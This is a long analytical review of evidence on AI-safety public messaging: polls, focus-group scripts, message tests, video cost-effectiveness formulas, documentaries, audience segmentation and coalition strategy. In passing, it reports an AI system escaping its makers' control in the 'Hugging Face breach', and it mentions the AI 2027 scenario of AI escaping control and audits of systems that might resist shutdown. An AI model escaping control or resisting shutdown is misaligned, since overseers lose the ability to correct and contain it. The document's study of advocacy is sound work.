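Hoes and Gilardi collected data that could help answer this question. One of their groups read headlines about immediate harms and was then asked about existential risk. But they had set out to test the complaint about distraction, and they do not estimate in their article how those headlines affected beliefs about extinction. Since they have published the data, another researcher could estimate this with little work. The result would cover only the first few minutes after reading, and headlines about bias or misinformation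 may not have the same effect as headlines about jobs.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that public discussion of present and future risks should not be "either-or". This seems right for individual opinions, since people can easily worry about two things at once. But a legislature has limited time and may pass only one AI law in a session, so one set of risks could still distract it from the other, and a survey of the public wouldn't detect that.

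Polls show that the same people often hold both concerns. The Los Angeles Times reports that about eight in ten Americans say it is highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many say the same about protecting workers. Even if these groups overlapped as little as possible, around six in ten adults would belong to both. In the CBS News poll, people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways. Fear about jobs may have led to the other fears, or a general distrust of technology companies may have produced both. Either way, an advocate who talks about jobs is often addressing people who already want humans to stay in control of AI, even if they haven't thought about extinction.

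### A sequence that needed a real incident

Engagious used a single script to try to lead people from concern about nearer harms to concern about extinction. It ran dial tests on 28–29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026 with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The script began with current problems, including jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy. It then turned to future ones, in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe or gain control over others, or AI itself threatens humanity. It ended with six proposed measures, including government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and more say for citizens over data centres.

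The researchers expected that discussing current harms first would win the audience's trust and make the future dangers easier to believe. This did not work well enough in the first round, when conservatives heard about jobs and children first but still doubted the future dangers. They doubted them until the second script replaced the company heads' warnings with the story of the Hugging Face breach. Engagious says it had not foreseen the need for a real example.

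The failure of the first round may be the best evidence so far on whether nearer harms lead people to take extinction seriously, and it is discouraging. Participants heard about both nearer and future harms from the same speaker, within minutes, and conservatives still treated them as separate. A campaign that spends a year on jobs before mentioning extinction would have to connect the two over a much longer time.

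The second round is more encouraging, but it's unclear what the opening contributed because all participants heard about current harms first. The breach might have been just as convincing by itself. To separate the two effects, researchers could randomly assign people to four scripts that cover current harms, the breach, both, or neither. By the sample-size formula given earlier, 1,600 people per script would be enough to detect a 5-point difference between any two, at a cost of about $16,000.

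Engagious also improved the opening between the rounds. The first script claimed that AI was making people dumber, which did poorly because people who used AI didn't think it was making *them* dumber. The second script called AI dehumanising, which did much better, especially with liberals. The stronger opening, as well as the breach, may therefore have helped the future dangers test better.

Focus groups have other weaknesses. Participants hear each other, so one person's horror can spread and look like several independent reactions. They may also sit through the whole script because they agreed to, while someone watching at home could enjoy the part about data centres and leave before the part about catastrophe. A script that moves from one subject to the other depends on people staying to the end. Engagious does not report how many people took part.

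The groups also heard an optimistic script from the other side and rejected its claims about longer lives, growth, and AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. That was encouraging for the safety campaigners, but real opponents can test and improve their scripts too.

The breach is also older news than it was in August. By 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. More people will have heard the story told in a way that suits one side or the other, so it may surprise them less than it surprised the focus groups.

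### The most effective claim may be false

The videos about nearer harms that win the most support may not describe AI accurately. Blue Rose Research analysed experiments on more than 1,000 influencer-style videos made between January 2025 and March 2026. The most effective combined AI with economic populism, which sets ordinary people against a wealthy elite. Blue Rose's example script opens with the claim that within five years "AI is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs". It then promises an "American Stability Plan", under which everyone who loses a job to AI gets another, with income protected up to $250,000. The plan also guarantees healthcare and housing, and profitable AI companies and billionaires would pay for it.

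The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank friendly to the technology industry, objected strongly. Its *Polling as Propaganda* argues that the 75% figure has no credible basis and is far from mainstream economic estimates. It concludes that Blue Rose is "optimizing disinformation" by measuring how well a false claim wins votes. ITIF opposes most of what the script proposes, so it has its own reasons to attack the script. But a forecast that three in four jobs will disappear by 2031 needs a source, and the script doesn't say who made it.

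ITIF also complains about leading questions. Blue Rose asked people to choose between helping workers who lose their jobs, even if that reduces technology companies' profits, and helping companies to innovate, even if they profit while eliminating jobs. Helping workers won by 58% to 20%. ITIF is right that this presents a conflict many economists would dispute, and a respondent who wants both innovation and help for workers has no good answer. ITIF is less convincing when it describes as circular the finding that 64% of Americans think the country is rigged for the elite, because that question also offered the opposite view, that things are mostly fair, and 26% chose it.

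Blue Rose's questions about optimism show how far the result depends on wording. When asked about the future development of AI, 44% of respondents were optimistic and 41% pessimistic, but when asked about its long-term impact on society, 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic. ITIF accuses Blue Rose of burying the near-even split while giving prominence to the 69% who think AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful. ITIF dismisses that last question as a science-fiction hypothetical, but it is the more important one for anyone who fears superintelligence.

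The dispute over the 75% claim points to a general problem with choosing messages by their effect, because the usual test does not check whether a message is true. Suppose a team tests five accurate scripts and five exaggerated ones. Exaggeration adds one point of support on average, and the scripts' effects otherwise vary with a standard deviation of one point. Even if the team measured every effect perfectly, an exaggerated script would rank first more than four times in five. The team could therefore choose a misleading script without anyone intending to mislead, just by including exaggerated scripts in the test and trusting the ranking.

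Blue Rose does not report how its example would have performed without the 75% claim. The promise of a guaranteed job may explain most of the result. The example therefore shows how a doubtful claim can appear successful in a test, but it doesn't prove that the claim caused the success.

A campaign against extinction has more to lose from such a claim than a political party that needs votes in November. If most jobs still exist in 2031, people who remember the advert will have a reason to dismiss the same campaigners' warnings about superintelligence. A test that measures opinion within minutes can't detect that damage. The simplest way to keep an inaccurate script from winning is to check accuracy before testing. Rethink Priorities compared taglines for effective altruism that had already passed such a check.

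Blue Rose also measures something different from what AI safety campaigners would want to know. Blue Rose Research's *New Research on Gas Prices* (2026) describes a May test of 21 messages on 5,474 people, which scored each message by how well it moved voters towards a Democratic candidate. The firm scored the AI videos the same way. A video can score well by making people angry at billionaires without changing what they think about AI. It might even reduce support for AI safety among Republicans by making the subject look partisan, although Blue Rose's published figures don't show whether this happens.

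### What worried workers ask for

An accurate message about jobs could still create demand for policies that do nothing to prevent extinction. When Blue Rose asked how the government should protect people from job losses caused by AI, 54% wanted it to ensure new jobs were available, 17% to give people money, and 15% to stay out. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* also finds that people prefer a jobs guarantee to a basic income. More people chose equal ownership of robots and AI systems by every citizen than any other arrangement.

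A government could adopt all these policies while companies carried on building superintelligence. Sharing the profits could make the problem worse, because citizens who received a dividend from AI would lose money if the government slowed AI development. However, Blue Rose's question did not offer slower development or safety tests as answers, so it can't show that people who fear for their jobs would reject either.

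Research on earlier automation suggests the same. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of how 33 parliaments discuss AI and work, reviews this research and reports that workers threatened by automation tend to support compensation, but not necessarily the longer-term investment in skills that governments often prefer. Political parties can respond with income protection, retraining, support for investment, or rules on how fast and on what terms employers introduce AI. Only the rules come close to what opponents of superintelligence want, and even a strict rule about AI in call centres would not stop a laboratory from training a dangerous system.

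The best experiment on job warnings and political demands is by Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. In October and November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a statement in which a fictional politician predicted that automation and AI would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, and promised to protect workers. Others read an optimistic statement or a balanced one, and a control group read nothing. Participants had to answer questions about their statement correctly to continue, so they gave it more attention than most people would give a real speech.

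The table shows how each statement changed people's answers compared with the control group, in percentage points. 64% of the control group already wanted politicians to intervene.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses as a reason | Were willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

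The pessimistic statement persuaded some people, and most of its effect on concern about job losses came from people who had previously been optimistic about AI and work. This is encouraging for advocates who want to reach people who aren't already worried. But the statement made people no more willing to sign a petition. According to the paper's subtitle, politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people, but only the optimistic and balanced statements had that effect.

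Nearly 43% of participants said they would support one of the petitions, but only about 3% of the sample signed one on Change.org. Some of the gap may exist because the survey company did not let the researchers provide the link until the end of the questionnaire. Even so, the gap is a reason to be cautious about the ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues, who asked people which messages would make them take actions such as signing a petition.

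Battiston and colleagues then asked which of nine policies people supported. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education, by similar amounts. But readers of the pessimistic statement were more supportive of taxing robots than readers of the optimistic one, while the optimistic and balanced statements raised support for innovation tax credits by 3.3 and 3.6 points. Warning people about jobs therefore made them want the government to act, but gave them little idea of which policies to prefer. People who haven't settled on a remedy may be open to one that also reduces existential risk.

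None of the nine policies in the study dealt directly with extinction risk. The closest was "stronger regulations on AI and social media", which could cover anything from a ban on superintelligence to an age limit for chatbots. The researchers also sorted people's written reasons into eight categories, including security risks and harm to humanity, but merged these into broader groups for their main analysis. Separating the categories again might show whether a warning about jobs made people more or less likely to mention humanity as a whole.

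A threat to a person's own job may have different effects from a general forecast. The pessimistic statement did not change how likely people thought they were to lose their own job. Battiston and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Anelli and others, which showed workers videos of a language model doing the main task of their occupation. The videos affected support for restrictive policies, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. So workers who see AI doing their job may think first about limiting it, which would suit advocates better than a demand for compensation.

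*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, another experiment, registered in June 2026, may clarify this. It randomly assigns people to different videos and measures their support for redistribution separately from their support for regulating AI. The registration gives no results. Even a clear increase in support for regulation would not show whether people wanted limits on dangerous systems or only on systems that might replace them.

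### Whether the worry lasts, and whether it has to spread

Battiston and colleagues contacted 2,991 of their participants again about two months later. By then, people who had read different statements no longer differed significantly in whether they wanted politicians to intervene, or in which policies they supported. Between the two surveys, Donald Trump won the American election and the German government fell, so participants had heard a lot of other political news.

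This is the closest thing to a study that follows people after a warning about jobs, and it suggests that the effect did not last. But the follow-up was too small to rule out a modest lasting effect. If both groups shrank by the same proportion, it included about 690 people who had read the pessimistic statement and about 870 from the control group. A comparison of that size would miss an effect half as large as the original about seven times in ten. The follow-up also provides no evidence about extinction, because the researchers did not ask about it.

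Job fears may never turn into fear of extinction, but Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the resulting laws matter more than people's reasons for supporting them. Public anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to laws that require companies to test systems before release, submit to independent audits, pay for the harm they cause and protect whistleblowers. Regulators could later apply the same powers and skills to more dangerous systems. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the precedent of environmental policy, in which separate concerns such as air quality, biodiversity and energy security eventually came together in one agenda.

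The first Engagious round gives this argument some support, because participants backed the six measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe. But those measures were fairly modest. Preventing superintelligence might require halting the most advanced research and reaching an agreement with China, and it is much less clear that a parent worried about chatbots would accept the sacrifices involved.

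Slowing AI down may be the demand most likely to appeal to both groups. More time would help workers adjust and help researchers find out whether advanced systems are safe. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 55% of Americans thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% thought it would be a bad one. When they had to choose, 73% preferred safe and responsible development to staying ahead of other countries. A union could ask for a slower pace to protect its members' jobs, even if those members had no opinion about superintelligence.

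Lawmakers, though, may prefer smaller measures. Trippenbach and colleagues call their route from everyday harms to broader laws contingent, although their summary concludes that the strategy "creates the conditions for successful regulatory change". They admit that campaigns could stall at parental controls, content warnings or age limits, which would calm the public without giving regulators any new powers over dangerous systems. AI companies might also fight back by calling the campaign a moral panic. To keep campaigns from stalling, Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to present each harm as evidence that AI as a whole needs rules, which means raising the larger danger while people are still angry about the smaller one.

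## Which formats and speakers reach people outside the movement?

Most people who see a campaign's message drop out before acting on it. The early steps are much easier to count than the later ones, so the figures campaigns publish mostly show how many people had a chance to see the message.

### From seeing a message to acting on it

| Step | What a campaign can count | What the count leaves out |
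|---|---|---|
| Shown | Subscribers, tickets, copies, times an advert appears | Whether anyone looked |
| Watched | Minutes watched, share who reach the end | Attention, and whether viewers are newcomers |
| Understood | Answers to questions about the content | Whether viewers agree |
| Believed | Difference from a control group | Whether the belief lasts |
| Acted | Emails, sign-ups or gifts through a tracked link | People who would have acted anyway, or who act years later |

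Multiplying audience size by a persuasion rate from a survey can overstate how many people changed their minds. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory made this kind of estimate in a comment on Abramovitch and Chen (2025), *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, which tried to compare AI safety videos by cost. The Observatory's surveys had suggested that 22% of people changed their minds after reading or watching an item, and he estimated that its media work had converted about 1.8 million people. That implies an audience of about 8 million, a figure which is based mostly on newspaper circulation and which he admitted may be too high. The 22% came from survey participants who had agreed to read the item, but many people who buy a newspaper never reach the article. If only a quarter of the 8 million read it, the estimate falls to 450,000, even before allowing for the surveys' lack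 of a control group.

Subscriber counts have a similar problem. Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a petition for a global slowdown of AI, advertises the support of creators with a combined total of over 300 million subscribers, including the YouTuber Mark Rober and the science channel Kurzgesagt. One person may subscribe to several of these channels and miss most of their videos. The number of signatures will be more informative. The Center for AI Safety, the group behind the 2023 statement on extinction, plans to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

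Campaigns rarely measure understanding, partly because YouTube doesn't show creators whether viewers followed the argument. A maker of interactive training videos, commenting on Abramovitch and Chen's estimate, suggested pausing videos to ask viewers questions. That would interrupt the story, but a campaign could try it on a small sample of viewers before release.

### The cost of a minute and the cost of an action

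In 2025, the career advice charity 80,000 Hours released a video about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes human control within a few years. The video cost about $160,000, including staff time, and by the end of the year people had watched it for 1.4 million hours.

cost per minute watched = $160,000 / (1,400,000 × 60) = $0.0019

Each dollar spent therefore produced nearly nine hours of viewing. The same team's next video cost about $174,000 and was watched for 419,000 hours, so each minute of viewing cost more than three and a half times as much. The first video had been out for three months longer, but viewing of both had already declined. One video's success is evidently a poor guide to how the next will do, even with the same presenter and a similar budget.

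Advertising costs far more per minute of viewing. Abramovitch and Chen estimate that a dollar spent on promoting a YouTube video buys about 8 minutes of viewing. A 30-second advert at the 2025 Super Bowl cost $8 million and reached 120 million Americans, which also works out at about 8 minutes per dollar. Neither figure includes production costs. But adverts reach the people this kind of campaign is aimed at, those who would never have chosen to watch a video about AI.

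Low-cost viewing time does not necessarily lead to action. In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, Trazzi (2025) compares two videos that promoted a tool the campaign group ControlAI built for emailing politicians about AI. One, by a small channel called Siliconversations, was almost entirely about sending the email. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. The other, by the much larger channel Rational Animations, had 1.4 million views. Based on conversations with the people involved, Trazzi believes it led to far fewer emails, though he gives no number.

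The table completes the comparison with invented figures, marked with an asterisk.

| | Siliconversations | Rational Animations |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 80,000 | 1,400,000 |
| Minutes watched per view | 3* | 5* |
| Emails sent | 2,000 | 1,000* |
| Cost | $10,000* | $100,000* |
| Cost per minute watched | 4.2 cents | 1.4 cents |
| Cost per email | $5 | $100 |

By these figures, the larger video gets three times as much attention per dollar but one-twentieth as many emails. A funder has to decide whether it wants attention or emails before comparing the videos.

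Emails are an imperfect measure too, because some senders probably cared about AI already, and a politician may pay little attention to repeated copies of a form letter. Trazzi concedes that counting immediate actions is short-sighted, because a video can be the first step in a career change that takes years. Organisations can detect some of these slow effects by asking new members and job applicants how they first heard about the subject.

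### How far a ranking of channels depends on its weights

Abramovitch and Chen wanted a unit that would let donors compare communication projects as they already compare health charities. They score each channel by dividing its quality-adjusted viewer minutes by its cost:

quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa is the quality of the audience, where 1 is a person drawn at random from the world's population. Qf is the fidelity of the message, meaning how well a minute of the video conveys something important compared with a minute by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber. Qm is how closely the message matches what the donor wants to say, from −1 for the opposite to 1 for a perfect match. Abramovitch and Chen found that good AI safety channels produce 150–300 minutes per dollar, adjusted for these three factors. The best results came from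 channels that earned money and from well-made videos of 5–30 minutes, which both did better than long podcasts and short clips.

The weights are judgements, and they can easily affect a channel's score more than the data do. Abramovitch and Chen say Qa will normally lie between 0.1 and 100, and Qf between 0.01 and 10, so two channels with identical viewing and costs could have scores that differ by a factor of a million. In practice the weights were much closer together, but they still differed enough to change the ranking. The table recalculates two scores from figures that the creators and Abramovitch exchanged in the comments.

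| Case | Minutes per dollar | Combined weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trazzi's TikTok clips, original weights | 160 | 0.1 | 16 |
| The same clips, Trazzi's weights | 160 | 1.0 | 160 |
| Miles, original estimate | 32 | 12 | 380 |
| Miles, with the audience weight given to Rational Animations | 32 | 4 | 130 |
| Miles, with his own figures for funding and viewing | 480 | 12 | 5,700 |

Changing the weights alone moves Trazzi's clips from nearly worthless to respectable. He has an obvious interest in the higher score, but his reasons have some merit. Most of the viewing was of clips several minutes long, and 61% of the audience was over 35. For Miles, the underlying figures are as uncertain as the weights. He had received about $300,000 in grants, but the original estimate counted $1 million, partly to allow for what he could have earned elsewhere. The estimate also left out his appearances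 on another channel, Computerphile, which account for most of his viewing.

The audience weight has a more serious problem for anyone trying to reach outsiders. Abramovitch asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and every one of them mentioned Miles first. But he found almost all of them at two social gatherings popular with the San Francisco AI crowd. Their answers are good evidence that Miles reaches future researchers, and Abramovitch weighted Miles's audience highly for that reason. A campaign that wants nurses and truck drivers to hear about AI should probably give such an audience a low weight.

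The formula also gives the hundredth minute a person watches the same weight as the first. Michael Dickens, another commenter, thought the first minute was worth much more, so he ranked the channels by views per dollar. Trazzi's TikTok clips came first by a wide margin, with 217 views per dollar compared with 36 for the 80,000 Hours channel, and Miles fell to seventh of ten. When Dickens combined views and minutes, the 80,000 Hours channel came first and the clips fifth.

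Advertisers' prices are some independent evidence that both measures are too simple. Drew Spartz, who runs the channel AI Species, reported that advertisers pay 10–100 times less for a view of a short clip than for a view of a long video, presumably because clips sell less. Yet his own 40-minute video earned about $7 per thousand views and his 10-minute video about $4, so the extra 30 minutes were worth less to advertisers than the first ten. But advertisers are paying for sales, and changing someone's mind about superintelligence may take longer than selling them a product.

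These figures cover only channels that survived long enough to be listed. A fund manager pointed out in the comments that a donor who funds ten new channels will also pay for the ones that fail. The estimate is more useful as a shared record of costs and viewing than as a ranking of channels.

### Books, podcasts, documentaries and marches

Sales of a book or film can include many purchases by people already in the movement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2026) told its supporters that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* might never have made the *New York Times* bestseller list without their help. It also asked them to buy opening-weekend tickets for a documentary, *The AI Doc*, because strong early sales lead more cinemas to show a film. These tactics are sensible, and a place on a bestseller list does bring in people outside the movement, but early sales partly measure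 how well the movement can organise its own supporters.

A book may reach more people through the interviews and talks it leads to, such as the Harvard lecture, than through its readers. In March 2026 a Canadian podcast, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026), introduced Nate Soares as worth hearing out even if his arguments did not convince everyone. Such an appearance costs a campaign almost nothing, and the host vouches for the guest. The movement's own podcasts are harder to judge. When creators had not supplied figures, Abramovitch and Chen assumed that people watched a third of each video, but Trazzi's most popular podcasts averaged 12%, so the assumption could overstate podcast viewing almost threefold. But YouTube figures leave out people who only listen.

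*The AI Doc* opened in cinemas on 27 March 2026 and later streamed on Peacock. In *Tristan Harris and Ted Tremper are WAKING UP Humanity to AI Extinction!*, Shapira told two people behind the film that listeners often say they are on his side, but then "it kind of dissipates". Harris's organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, tries to prevent this with a page, also called *The AI Doc*, that directs people who have just seen the film to a report on what needs to change and a movement they can join. The number who join would be a better measure of the film's effect than its ticket sales.

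Jessica Nolan found that Al Gore's climate documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006) raised viewers' knowledge, concern and willingness to cut their emissions, but this willingness did not necessarily turn into action a month later. The economist Grant Jacobsen looked at purchases of carbon offsets instead of survey answers. In the two months after the film's release, purchases rose by about 50% in areas near a cinema that showed it, relative to other areas, but he found little sign that the effect lasted. This suggests that a documentary can get people to act if they have something easy to do soon afterwards.

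Marches give people something to do, but few want to attend a small one, as the turnout in San Francisco suggested. MIRI asks supporters to pledge to march in Washington only if 100,000 others make the same pledge. This removes the fear of a small turnout, though the pledge is easy to make because the march may never happen. Protests can also affect people who stay at home. After Just Stop Oil blocked a London motorway in November 2022, support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9% among people surveyed both before and after. The survey had no control group, so other news may have contributed.

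### An advert without an argument

MIRI wrote in 2024 that it would try many channels because their effectiveness was hard to measure. In November 2026 it launched its most ambitious attempt to reach the general public, a short film made with the agency Don't Panic. The plans included cinema screenings and outdoor advertising in New York. The campaign's website, *Do not accept*, imitates the terms and conditions that people agree to without reading. Its seven terms include accepting that nobody understands how AI systems work, that companies keep breaking their safety commitments, and that AI systems are already escaping their makers' control, which the Hugging Face breach illustrates.

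rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, doubted that the film would convince anyone new to the subject. Neither the film nor the website defined superintelligence, and some viewers might confuse it with "Super Intelligence", President Trump's new name for AI in general. The film says that superintelligence threatens everything we love but not why. It therefore arouses strong feelings about human extinction, which almost everyone already opposes, and then asks people to stop something they have no reason to connect with it. Viewers have to visit the website to find the argument, and rcc doubted that they would bother.

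Caleb Biddulph replied that people know the idea from films such as *The Terminator* and already distrust AI companies. He thought the movement had plenty of intellectual arguments but too few emotional appeals. Seth Herd added that a society advertises what it cares about, so a lack of adverts suggests that hardly anyone is worried. rcc agreed that emotion was a good way to reach people, but thought most people knew AI from useless helpdesk chatbots, which make a takeover sound absurd.

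The polls support Biddulph on one point. Most Americans already see at least a moderate risk to humanity, so a film doesn't have to build the whole case, and a reminder might make the issue more salient. A sentence of explanation might still help, since the effects of information tend to last longer than those of reminders. Herd's view that any advertising is better than none goes too far, because the money spent on a cinema campaign could pay for a better film.

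MIRI does not appear to have published any results yet. It could settle much of the argument by showing one group the film, another the film with an added explanation, and a third an unrelated advert, then asking them the next day what the film claimed and why. With 1,600 people per group, this would cost about $12,000. If it also chose the towns for cinema screenings at random, it could compare website visits from towns that did and did not show the film.

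### Twenty kinds of people

A campaign can divide the public into groups and look for the most promising ones to address. Trippenbach and colleagues based the groups "Tech-Positive Urbanites" and "World Guardians" on a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries. For each of fifteen questions, respondents placed themselves on a slider between two opposing statements.

The researchers first rescaled the slider answers so that every question had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, which combines questions that people tend to answer in similar ways. The first component is the weighted sum of the fifteen answers that varies most from person to person. The second is the weighted sum that varies most without being correlated with the first, and so on. The first three components captured 49% of the variation, so a map of the public drawn from them leaves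 out about half of the variation in people's answers.

A second method, a Gaussian mixture model, treats the respondents as points in a cloud made of overlapping bell-shaped clusters. It estimates each person's chance of belonging to each cluster:

chance of belonging to group k = (share of people in k × density of k at that person's position) / (the same product added up over all groups)

Each person then joined their likeliest group. Someone with a 40% chance of being a World Guardian and a 35% chance of being something else would therefore count as a World Guardian. To choose the number of groups, the researchers used a score that rewards a close fit and penalises complexity:

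BIC = (number of parameters × log of the number of respondents) − 2 × log-likelihood

The model with twenty groups had the lowest score, which is the best. The groups may not be twenty distinct kinds of people, because fitting even a single skewed distribution of opinion takes several bell curves.

The groups are also small, averaging about 500 respondents, or 100 per country. A percentage based on 100 people has a margin of error of nearly 10 points. Trippenbach and colleagues chose five of the twenty groups because their members were more likely to take civic action and were either more worried about AI or felt their jobs were more exposed to it. Choosing the best five exaggerates their promise for the same reason that the winning message in a test looks better than it is.

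To show that the groups are real, researchers could repeat the analysis on a fresh sample and see whether similar groups appear. They could also question the same people six months later to see how many had changed group. Neither test would show that the groups need different messages. The message test's published results don't show this either, because they are broken down by characteristics such as age, sex and vote rather than by these groups. To detect a 5-point difference in a message's effect between two groups, researchers would need about 3,100 people in each of four cells (each group with and without the message). If each group made up 5% of adults, they would have to screen about 125,000 people to find enough.

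Even if World Guardians are a real group, they can be hard to reach, because no advertising platform sells access to them. The survey suggests that they prefer national and local television news, so a campaign could advertise there and ask a sample of viewers the fifteen questions to see how many belong to the group. If World Guardians made up 5% of adults and 6% of those viewers, the targeting would have achieved almost nothing.

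### Who people will listen to

Most well-known speakers on AI risk are scientists, executives or writers from the technology world, and many are white men. Some advocates suspect that this puts off people who don't identify with the speakers. They may be right, but in several surveys women supported a pause and regulation more than men did, so audiences do not simply side with people who look like them.

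Experiments on vaccines give clearer evidence about speakers than anything on AI. In 2021 Chu, Pink and Willer showed 1,765 unvaccinated American Christians an endorsement of Covid vaccines by Francis Collins, a geneticist who then directed the National Institutes of Health. Those who also learned that Collins and many other medical experts were religious trusted medical experts more and were more willing to get vaccinated, and the effect was strongest among the most religious. In another experiment that year, unvaccinated Republicans' stated intention to get vaccinated was 7% higher after Republican politicians endorsed the vaccine than after Democrats did.

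People without credentials can sometimes persuade better than experts. Alsan and Eichmeyer varied who recommended vaccination to Black and white men without a college degree, and found that ordinary people were more effective than medical experts, especially with the men least willing to be vaccinated. Clergy can also be influential. In an experiment in Afghanistan, a man asked day labourers to give money to a hospital. The share who gave rose from 50% when he wore ordinary clothes to 83% when he dressed as a cleric.

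These results suggest that the speaker matters most when an audience distrusts the usual experts. Conservatives' cool response to warnings from company heads fits this pattern. But the type of speaker did not consistently predict success in the adverts that Hewitt and colleagues analysed, so using a pastor won't make every script persuasive. Warnings about superintelligence also require people to accept an unfamiliar claim about the world, whereas vaccine endorsements require them to trust advice about something simple. A truck driver can speak with authority about losing work to AI but may struggle to answer questions about how a system could escape.

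Advocates could test the effect of the speaker by having a scientist, a former laboratory employee, a pastor and a truck driver read the same script to separate groups. With a control group and 1,600 people in each group, the test would cost about $20,000.

### Training new creators

Several organisations hope to find speakers who don't sound like the movement. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes a month-long bootcamp of the same name, for which nearly 60 creators moved to Berkeley at the start of July 2026. MIRI paid part of the cost. Participants lived there rent-free and had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day, on almost any subject, or leave. The Frame, a training programme that Akshyae Singh co-founded, is more conventional. Mox's *The Creator Fellowship* announces a paid, full-time, three-month course for twenty people.

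The bootcamp could have produced about 1,800 videos. Few people will ever see most of them, but the effort may still be worthwhile because a handful of hits attract most of the viewing online. If one video in 500 reached a million people (an invented rate), 1,800 videos would produce three or four hits on average. A creator whose followers are interested in fashion or comedy can also reach people who would never search for videos about AI. But a 15-second clip has little room for an explanation, and creators new to the subject may repeat mistakes that their viewers can't detect.

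Mox supports its plan by claiming that each dollar spent on AI safety video buys about 120 minutes of viewing. That average comes from existing channels, so it is weak evidence of what twenty beginners will achieve. The programmes could find out by choosing at random among applicants of similar promise, then comparing the audiences of those accepted and those rejected six months later. They should also ask a sample of viewers whether they had heard of AI safety before, since a fellowship's main task is to reach people who hadn't, and twenty popular channels for the same San Francisco audience would not do that.

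## How can a movement work with people who will not join it?

The campaign group ControlAI sponsored an episode of *SciShow*, a YouTube programme by the science presenter Hank Green, and the episode drew 1.8 million views, more than 200 times as many as all the videos on ControlAI's own channel got in 2025 and early 2026. Green doesn't share the group's main fear. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), he leans towards thinking that "it's silly to think AI would kill us". ControlAI could still work with him because it was only paying for access to his audience.

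Other kinds of cooperation need more agreement. The table lists five, roughly in order of how much they ask of a partner.

| Form | Partners must agree on | Partners may leave open | How a partner leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing one sentence | The sentence | Reasons, remedies, all other politics | Asks the organisers to remove its name |
| Backing one bill | A remedy, its definitions and its penalties | Reasons, other laws | Withdraws its endorsement |
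| Sharing a platform | A theme, and appearing together | The remedy | Declines the next invitation |
| Standing coalition | Priorities, money, who speaks for the group | Ultimate aims, separate campaigns | Splits, often in public |
| Membership | Purpose, rules, leaders | Private philosophy, party | Resigns |

Appearing together in public requires less agreement about policy than endorsing the same bill, but it links the partners' reputations more closely, because few people read the list of groups that endorsed a bill, while a photograph of two political enemies on one stage can reach millions.

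### Agreeing on what to do but not on why

People often support the same decision for reasons that contradict each other. One person may want to save an endangered species because it could yield a medicine, and another because animals have rights. They can back the same law without settling who is right. In 1995 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorised agreement.

Sunstein also described the reverse case, in which people share a principle but disagree about what it requires. Almost everyone thinks murder is wrong, but people disagree about whether abortion is murder. The difference matters to a movement counting its allies, because partners who want the same law for different reasons can get it passed, while partners who agree only on wording will discover their disagreement when somebody drafts the law.

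Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy in 2021. Researchers worried about present harms and those worried about advanced future systems seemed to be drifting into separate camps. Stix and Maas proposed that the two groups cooperate on policies that served both, while keeping their own views about which problem mattered most. Independent audits of AI systems are an obvious candidate. But checking for discrimination in hiring takes different skills from checking whether a system would resist being switched off. If the budget covers only one kind of audit, the two groups will have to argue again about which problem matters most.

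In 1986 the sociologist David Snow and three colleagues described how movements find such partners. In frame bridging, a movement contacts people who already hold compatible views but have no link to it. In frame extension, it widens its message to include something that potential supporters care about. Since most Americans already see at least a moderate risk from AI, a campaign can do a lot of bridging just by giving worried people an organisation to contact. Adding workers' rights to its demands would be extension, which is a bigger step because union members will expect the campaign to keep fighting for workers after it has gained their support.

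### Must people accept effective altruism to do the work?

Claire Zabel led a team at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist causes, that made grants to build the longtermist community. In a memo written in 2022 and published in 2023, she argued that the movement should put less weight on effective altruism and longtermism when recruiting people to reduce existential risk.

Many effective altruists came to care about existential risk by accepting first that they should use evidence to help others, then that future generations matter enormously, and finally that extinction is the greatest threat to those generations. Like Alexander and Nanda, Zabel thought newcomers could skip the first two steps, since a threat to their own lives was reason enough to act. She pointed out that people with no interest in effective altruism do much of the valuable work in global health and farm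 animal welfare, and she expected the same to be possible for existential risk.

Zabel worried that the movement was losing capable people who found its ideas too utilitarian or too philosophical, or who didn't enjoy its members' company. She also thought members might overrate their own route into the work because they had taken it themselves, it had brought many of them status, and it attracted people they liked. She proposed new courses, events and organisations built around existential risk, and a medium-sized shift of effort for a few years, while keeping the old route open.

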